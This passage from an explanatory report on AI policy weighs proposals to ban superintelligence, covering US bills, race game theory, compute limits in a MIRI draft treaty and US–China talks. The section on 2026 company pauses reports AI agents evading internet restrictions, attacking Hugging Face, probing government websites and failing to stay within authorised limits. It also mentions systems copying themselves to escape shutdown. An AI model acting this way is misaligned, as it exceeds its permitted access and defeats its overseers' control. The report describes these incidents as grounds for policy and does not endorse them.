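| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna, planned) | Federal safeguards against AI that improves itself | Ban on models capable of this until the safeguards exist |
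| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | Emergency order if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Shutdown order after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Full disclosure to federal evaluators | No deployment without disclosure |
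| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None |

Ro Khanna's plan is the closest to a ban. Khanna, a California Democrat who also co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. If superintelligence is most likely to come from that process, as Scher and colleagues fear, forbidding it might achieve most of what a ban on superintelligence is meant to achieve. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

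The FRONTIER Act is stronger than its reputation as a moderate bill suggests. An emergency order under the act could suspend a company's development or internal use of a model, so the government would not have to wait for a public release. But the commerce secretary would first have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. If nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, that finding will often come too late, and a secretary who serves a president like Trump might never make the finding at all.

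A shutdown requirement protects even less against superintelligence. Under Ted Lieu's bill, the government could order a shutdown when an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents. That could limit the damage from an agent attacking hospitals, for instance, but it would do little about a system that could copy itself elsewhere before anyone gave the order.

### Steps towards a ban, or substitutes for one

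MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, supports the evaluation bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, developers would have to disclose a model's data, code and "weights" (the numbers that training adjusts) before deploying it, and evaluators would look for ways people could lose control of it. MIRI hopes the government would learn enough from this to decide what to do next.

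The best argument for milder bills as steps towards a ban seems to be that officials cannot enforce a ban without knowing who is training which models. A disclosure law would give them both that information and the staff they would need. A record of evaluations might also help persuade sceptical legislators, particularly if the results were alarming.

The same bills could just as easily become substitutes for a ban. Many voters already prefer safety standards to a broad ban, and a politician who has voted for audits can tell them that Congress has dealt with the problem. If evaluators found nothing wrong with a model, its developer could present that as government approval, even though nobody knows how to test whether a superintelligence would be safe.

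The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act would create something that a ban needs, such as inspectors, a register of large training runs or a legal power to stop one. Bills that let victims of hacking sue the operators of AI agents would not, though they may be good policy for other reasons. Restrictions on exporting AI chips, which Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may pass before the end of the year, are harder to classify. They could give officials experience in tracking chips, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead in the race that a ban would end.

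The accord is the clearest substitute. It creates no public body or legal power, but it lets the president say he is doing something about AI. California offers only weak evidence about how such compromises develop. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but Wiener won a seat in the House in November and now proposes federal rules with independently verified safety standards.

### How far concern is from law

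Governments have not come close to agreeing even on measures much weaker than a ban. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. The limits could be as modest as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. After Trump's speech to the UN, an agreement that includes the United States and meets the deadline looks very unlikely.

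In the United States, most voters say they support a ban on superintelligence, and AI company employees have endorsed a bill for one. But the law passed in California, where most of the leading companies are based, only requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The elections may bring the law closer to a ban, but audits or shutdown rules would probably come first.

Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal ban would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and nothing he said in September suggests that he would sign. Some of the experts Scher and colleagues cite expect AI to be able to automate AI research by 2028, so Congress's first realistic chance to pass a ban might come after the period when the ban's supporters think it is most needed.

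## Would rival companies and states agree to stop?

AI companies often say they would slow down if their rivals did too, and governments say much the same about other governments. Whether they would stop depends on how dangerous they think the race is and how much they trust each other.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or stop. Winning the race safely is worth 5 to a developer, and a joint stop is worth 4. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the expected value of each choice to a developer.

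| Choice | If the other stops | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Race, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Race, with a 40% risk of catastrophe | 3 | 1.5 |

With a 10% risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2.25, though each would get 4 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has little reason to trust the other's promise to stop, because either would gain by breaking it.

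With a 40% risk, a developer who expects the other to stop should stop too, since stopping then yields 4 and racing yields 3, but one who expects the other to race should still race. If *q* is the chance that the other stops, stopping yields 4*q* and racing yields 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* is above 60%. Two developers could therefore both believe that the race has a 40% chance of killing them and still race, because each thinks the other is less than 60% likely to stop.

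The game changes from the first kind to the second at a risk of 20%. Just above that level, a developer would need to be almost certain that the other would stop. It would need only 33% confidence at a risk of 60%, and 14% at a risk of 80%, so fear of the risk can partly make up for a lack of trust.

A joint stop works only if both developers think the risk is high. If one puts it at 40% and the other at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first should then race too. On these numbers, the 10% that the median AI researcher gave in AI Impacts' survey would be too low to make a developer stop. But the cut-off depends on how attractive a joint stop is. If people could keep most of the benefits of AI during a stop, so that the stop was worth 4.8, racing would no longer be the better choice once the risk reached 4%.

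Verification would reassure each side and make cheating less tempting. At a 10% risk, cheating is no longer worthwhile if the other side has more than a 22% chance of noticing early and rejoining the race on equal terms.

So far, losing the race has been counted as being as bad as a catastrophe. A government might see it that way if it expected the winner to conquer it, but most companies would surely rather lose to a competitor than die. If a rival's safe victory is worth 2 instead of 0, then at a 40% risk the confidence each side needs that the other will stop falls from 60% to 47%, and if it is worth 4, to 23%. At a 10% risk both still race, because a milder defeat doesn't make it any less tempting to win while the other side has stopped.

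Stopping alone can even be a developer's best choice if its rival would be more careful without competition. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% when one developer races and 40% when both do, and a rival's safe victory is worth 4. If the other developer races, stopping yields 3 and joining the race yields 2.7. Stopping is also better if the other stops. Two companies with similar values should find it easier to stop than two hostile superpowers, even if both pairs agree about the danger, because each company would value the other's safe victory more.

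### How rivalry erodes safety

Developers who keep racing can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

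A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. If nobody knows how capable any team is, *n* teams settle where these effects balance, at

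*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore increase the danger. The danger falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, which is what a high *μ* means.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas when *μ* is 1, meaning that the largest possible advantage in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

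| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Extra teams usually increase the risk too. They can reduce it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

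Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, but acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities could undermine that trust. Negotiators of a ban would face the same difficulty. Each side would need to know that the other had stopped, but might be tempted to resume if it learned how close the other had come.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* objects that teams need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world, and proposes adding a government regulator to the model. Teams do need everyday reliability, but a system can be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous once it is much more capable. A regulator could make a bigger difference by setting a minimum level of safety that no team could undercut.

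### Whether a handful of people could settle it

In *An easy coordination problem?*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2026) doubts that stopping the race is as hard as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say AI poses a huge risk and are racing to build it. If the four met and decided to pause together, she thinks they could probably persuade whoever else they needed and work out how to police the agreement.

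China's leader would also have to agree. Grace asks whether he is really beyond reason or incentives, or whether the others have nothing he wants. She adds that the four include a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and she does not think they are trying their hardest. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had already argued that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity should at least consider not building it.

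One objection is that most of these executives have less power than they seem to. Their boards and investors expect progress, so a chief executive who stopped might soon be replaced. Staff who wanted to continue could also join a competitor. Musk has more control over his company but still needs outside capital. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

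The list of people is also too short. It omits Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the heads of Chinese AI companies and Donald Trump, any of whom could undermine a deal. An executive may also sincerely fear AI but think his own company is most likely to build it safely. In the game above, he would put the risk of racing below 20% for his own company and well above 20% for the others.

These are good reasons why no executive stops alone, but weaker reasons not to negotiate. Boards and investors might accept a halt that bound every competitor, since their companies would not fall behind. Grace seems right that a few people could start an agreement, though keeping it would take many more.

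### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their own models caused trouble. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

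OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had evaded internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

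None of these companies waited for a rival to pause too. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the game, in which a company never voluntarily gives up a competitive advantage. But the companies were reacting to failures they had already seen, and each could decide for itself when to resume. A halt before superintelligence would last much longer and might have to begin without an accident to justify it.

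Anthropic's policy shows how competition limits such restraint. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is reasonable for a company that thinks pausing would only make it lose the race. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause while the race was close.

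In an essay on 12 September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

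Three of the four people Grace named had publicly supported a slower pace within six months of her essay, but they had not agreed to stop. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead, and Amodei left the harder step of setting a common pace to negotiation. The evaluators could make that step easier, since they would be well placed to tell each company whether the others were complying.

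According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a product on its own, but his argument holds only if every company recognises danger in time and accepts the commercial loss. A single company that doesn't could endanger everyone.

Opinion inside Meta may be less settled than that suggests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning against a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them, and said researchers would have to depart from the "default path". His alternative was technology that gives people more autonomy, rather than a halt.

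### How far China is behind

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the leading American companies, though the gap may have changed since. They added that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence. If it is years away, the six-month delay that an American halt might bring would make little difference.

Test scores give a rough idea of the gap. On an index that combines many tests, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026, and the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own leading model. A difference in points does not translate directly into months, and a company may have stronger unreleased models.

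The gap in chips appears to be larger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind". He was defending American restrictions on chip sales, so he had a reason to stress China's weakness. A country can also be years behind in making chips but only months behind in AI, if its companies obtain foreign chips or use their own efficiently.

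American export controls may widen the gap between American and Chinese AI for now while giving China more reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict. In November the United States tightened its rules against smuggling and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The new rules reportedly slowed some Chinese models. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba says it is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

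How confident each side must be that the other will stop depends on which is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race between the two, the risk of catastrophe is 40%, and the original values still apply. The leader should then stop only if it is at least 71% confident that the follower will stop too, while the follower needs to be only about 38% confident that the leader will. A country that knew it was behind should therefore be easier to persuade, provided it took the danger seriously.

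Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If both governments expect to win, each will demand more from a deal than the other thinks it deserves.

Some Americans conclude that the United States should stay ahead and use its lead for safety work. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) objects that racing ahead might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. He compares racing to driving towards a cliff in fog. He adds that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over an enemy, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that accepted this would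 have less reason to fear being second, but just as much reason to fear somebody else building one.

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials regularly call for cooperation on AI risk, though in general terms. In September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua.

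Supporters of a ban also want to keep AI under human control, but someone who believes engineers can control superintelligence could endorse the same words and keep building it. China has not proposed a limit on how capable AI may become in any of these statements.

China's preference for the United Nations could also complicate a deal. Trump rejects what he calls "globalist regulation", and the MIRI draft would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Chinese government may be willing to compromise, since it has agreed to two-way talks, but it would have to explain to other countries why two powers should decide for everyone.

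On 4 December, Guo accused countries that restrict technology exports of building a "technological iron curtain". Anews also reports that China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. China therefore does not object to controls in principle, and it might accept restrictions that applied to both sides.

### The US–China dialogue

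The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The agreement was one of eight points from Xi's visit to Washington, alongside tariff cuts and a trade council. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump said Xi liked the name "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, without confirming or denying Trump's account.

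They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely reason to use it. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving the control of nuclear weapons.

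Such a channel could help make the fear mutual, though it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. A government that learned of its rival's accidents would have evidence of the danger that did not come from its own campaigners or companies, and it would know that its rival had seen the same evidence. The effect would be small if each side reported only what the other would have discovered anyway.

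Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control and let the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Under Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing testing methods would be safer than sharing results, which might reveal how close the race was.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent, who announced this, said it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to define a major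 military action or say how much human involvement is enough.

The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump gave no details or date. At the summit, he had still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so he may mean rules about use or accidents rather than limits on capability.

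McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The military agreement and the promise of guardrails go slightly beyond that, at least nominally. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written text on guardrails would be a better sign than anything they have announced, but even that would fall far short of an agreement to stop.

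### What a coalition could offer reluctant states

In the game, modest incentives can matter a great deal. At a 10% risk, a developer whose rival stops gains only 0.5 more by racing than by stopping. A reward for stopping or a penalty for cheating worth slightly more than that would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both would stop if they trusted each other. Real governments do not calculate so precisely, but because the risk of catastrophe already makes superintelligence less attractive, a coalition's incentives would not necessarily have to match everything a country hoped to gain from it.

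Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This access would resemble the bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets countries without nuclear weapons have nuclear power. It should appeal most to countries that could never win the race to build AGI and would otherwise depend on American or Chinese companies. The coalition could use sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls against countries that refused.

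China is behind in AI, so it might object that a halt would preserve America's advantage by leaving American companies with the best existing models. Some Americans would object that a halt would give up the US lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge their proposed agreement would do. Sharing existing models for civilian use could answer the Chinese objection, but it would make the American one harder to answer.

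The United States could offer China chips in return for an agreement, but the offer may lose its value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy under licence, because they want to build their own. Yet the latest controls reportedly hurt some Chinese developers, so access to better chips in monitored data centres might still be attractive. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. If that remains American policy, China will have less to gain from an agreement each year as its own chips improve.

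The two governments could also exchange concessions unrelated to superintelligence. They are already negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of their trade truce. The United States wants fewer cyberattacks by Chinese AI, and China wants fewer export controls. Including AI in a larger bargain would give each side more to offer, but a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could then end the whole agreement.

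Shared dangers short of extinction may be a better basis for a deal. Scher and colleagues point out that governments could support a halt even if they don't fear a misaligned superintelligence, because it would also reduce mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the risk of war. A ruling party might support it just to keep any company from becoming more powerful than the state. Each of these reasons makes a joint stop more valuable, so governments would need less fear of extinction to agree to one.

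Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, because both are influential and lead in AI. That seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips and on trade with one or both. A government that believes superintelligence would permanently free it from that dependence is less likely to join. It would value that freedom more than any data centres the coalition could offer, so the coalition would have to convince it of the danger or stop it by force.

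## What would have to be restricted for a ban to hold?

Governments that agreed to a ban would still have to define what each of them must not do. They would have to restrict something people can observe before anyone builds superintelligence, because by then the law might be useless. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Anything that can be observed earlier will match the danger only roughly.

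### Three ways to define the forbidden system

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence by capability, and its sponsors have described the definition in two ways. Their summary covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

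The summary's wording would probably forbid too much. Leading models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could use that wording against products on sale. The press release's wording is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which people to compare the AI with and what counts as a domain. Some existing models might qualify as superintelligence if each school subject is a domain, but superintelligence could be much further away if each occupation is one.

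A definition based on capability can also cover too little, because it applies only once a system has the capability. A developer might train a model in good faith and discover afterwards that it was illegal. Under the bill, a new federal department would then supervise the destruction of the superintelligence. This would work only if the superintelligence could not prevent it. The bill's immediate pause on large training runs would avoid the problem, but only until the department has set its rules.

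The MIRI draft relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government would therefore have to show only how much computing the developer did, which is far easier than showing what the finished model could do.

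A compute limit can forbid large models that are harmless, so the draft agreement lets the agency that runs it make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the usual limit. The limit can also allow small models that are dangerous, which becomes more likely every year as training methods improve.

Aguirre combines both approaches. He classifies systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his examples, a self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, GPT-4 only in generality, and the protein-folding program AlphaFold only in intelligence. Developers could train systems like these without permission. They would have to register a system strong in two of the properties. For one strong in all three, they would need a regulator's approval before training it and a guarantee before release that the risk of major harm was acceptably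 low. They would also have to include a shutdown switch that nobody could remove.

Aguirre adds two hard limits, of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. The second is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. This limit restricts how fast a model can run, which a limit on training does not.

His classification describes the dangerous systems better than a compute limit does, but regulators would have to use a lot of judgement to apply it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a long task without supervision, and the models behind such agents have broad and often expert knowledge, so a strict regulator could put many current agents in the category that needs a safety guarantee. If nobody can give that guarantee, the rule would ban products that companies already sell.

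A lenient regulator might accept a company's claim that its model is "passive", meaning it only answers questions, even though customers could add software that lets it act. Aguirre anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. He also acknowledges that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so a company could approach the forbidden combination without intending to.

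The hard limits do little to prevent AGI. Aguirre himself says that a limit on computing power is unlikely to stop a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and when he wrote in 2025, 10^27 was more than anyone had used to train a model. He mainly wants the limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on licensing and strict liability to control AGI. This division is reasonable if regulators would have time to act after AGI is built. If AGI could quickly build superintelligence, the limit on training needs to be much lower, as it is in the MIRI draft.

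### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The draft would set a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of models that exist when the agreement begins.

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, without monitoring. Owners of larger clusters would have to put them in facilities open to inspection within 120 days. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and Scher and colleagues put their 2025 price at about $500,000. The limit on cluster size is meant to make large illegal training runs impractically slow.

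An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of numerical precision, so 16 can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and 5 years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use less precise numbers, which doubles the chips' full speed, and would reach 50% of that higher speed. The table gives both estimates.

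| Training operations | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of full speed | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of existing models | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 | Limit on all new training | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit works reasonably well against new models, because few people would run an illegal project for years to produce a model weaker than those already available. It is much less effective against changes to existing models. Many developers have published their models' weights, and anyone with a copy of an "open-weight" model can train it further. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the 10^23 limit in a few months and continue past it. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, but that would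 only double the time needed.

The draft is also unclear about how to count further training. It defines the limit by the size of a training run, so a company might argue that ten runs on the same model, each just below 10^23, are legal. A limit on the model's total would be safer. Aguirre's accounting method adds any further training to the model's original total. If developers train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, the method also counts the computing power that went into the larger one. Otherwise, a developer could get some of the benefit of a huge model while reporting only a small training run.

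For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, data and estimated computing needs in advance. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an official list. The agency could stop a run that showed worrying abilities. This would make training a medium-sized model much slower and less private, even for a company with no interest in superintelligence.

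Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They chose a limit of 10^24 operations because they do not expect models trained with that much computing power to be dangerous using 2025 methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Setting the limit below the leading models leaves some margin in case methods improve, but a new company could not legally train a model equal to those its established competitors would keep selling.

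### Why a compute limit weakens with time

Suppose the best models now take 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A limit of 10^24 is 500 times lower, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same capability fits under a limit *L* after

ln(5 × 10^26 / *L*) / ln(*r*) years

The table shows how quickly this happens at different rates of progress.

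| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until it fits under 10^24 | Years until it fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At a rate of three times a year, it would therefore take less than ten years before people could train a model equal to today's best without permission, and at 60 times a year, it would take less than three.

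The usual estimate of three times a year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues. Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so six times is slightly above it. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using results from 2012 to 2023, so their estimate mostly misses later gains from training models to reason through problems step by step.

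The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft. In a December 2025 LessWrong post, he estimated that the rate might be a factor of 16 to 60 a year for catching up with a capability someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Under a ban, nobody would be producing stronger models to copy, so these rates probably overstate how fast the limit would weaken.

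Other measurements show slower progress. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He thinks a fixed limit on computing power would soon become useless if the amount needed for the most capable AI fell at a similar rate.

A model as good as today's best is not a superintelligence, so the limit would not necessarily fail on the dates in the table. If superintelligence would take 100 times as much computing power as today's best models, and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would drop below 10^24 after almost ten years instead of 5.7. Nobody knows the real multiple, which could be 10 or a million, or whether more computing power would be enough on its own.

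Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could lower it immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that. To offset five years of threefold annual progress, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in about a week, so governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters too.

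Companies can also make up for less training by using more computation when a model answers a question. Scher and colleagues worried that this had already begun with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Aguirre's limit on running speed, 10^20 operations a second, would restrict this only for very large systems.

### Why the draft restricts research

If better methods can defeat a compute limit, a lasting ban has to slow the search for those methods. The MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research:

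- ways of training general-purpose AI that make it much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many small or distant clusters;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agency would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under monitoring. People could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research, or help with it from another country. Research on specific uses of AI, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

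The two restrictions on chips protect the monitoring system. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so it is easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could let someone avoid the few factories that governments can watch.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research on training methods. First, steady progress would eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Second, sudden progress could do the same with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's. Current models learn from much more data than a person needs, which they say suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

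The first two reasons are strong, and the restrictions would have to be tight. To keep a model as good as today's best from fitting under 10^24 for 30 years, governments would have to hold progress to a factor of about 1.23 a year, instead of three. Even then, one discovery as important as the transformer would shorten the 30 years to about 20. The third reason is more speculative, but it could justify the broadest restrictions, since almost any research on how minds learn might lead to a new kind of AI.

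The hardest part would be deciding what to forbid. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate languages, so an official might have approved it as research on a particular use. That would have been a serious mistake, but rejecting everything that might turn out to be equally important would stop a lot of harmless work. Alignment research is also hard to classify. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

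Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the restrictions could be narrow enough to have negligible effects outside AI, though they might have to be fairly broad within it. In the United States, the restrictions could also conflict with freedom of speech. A 1946 law makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled whether the government can apply that rule to private citizens.

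A ban could omit research restrictions if governments intended it to last only a few years. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP on training compute would still keep new models weaker than today's best for more than five years. A ban lasting several decades would probably have to restrict research as well.

### When running a model becomes dangerous

The MIRI draft mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models, which makes it much easier to enforce. Training requires chips to exchange data far faster than running a model does, so governments could connect chips with slow cables that would let a data centre run models but make large-scale training impractical.

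Slow cables would not stop an AI from doing AI research, because the research involves running the AI rather than training it. The AI could look for better training methods without breaking any limit on training. Scher and colleagues warn that if a system could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would be more invasive. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to require such controls.

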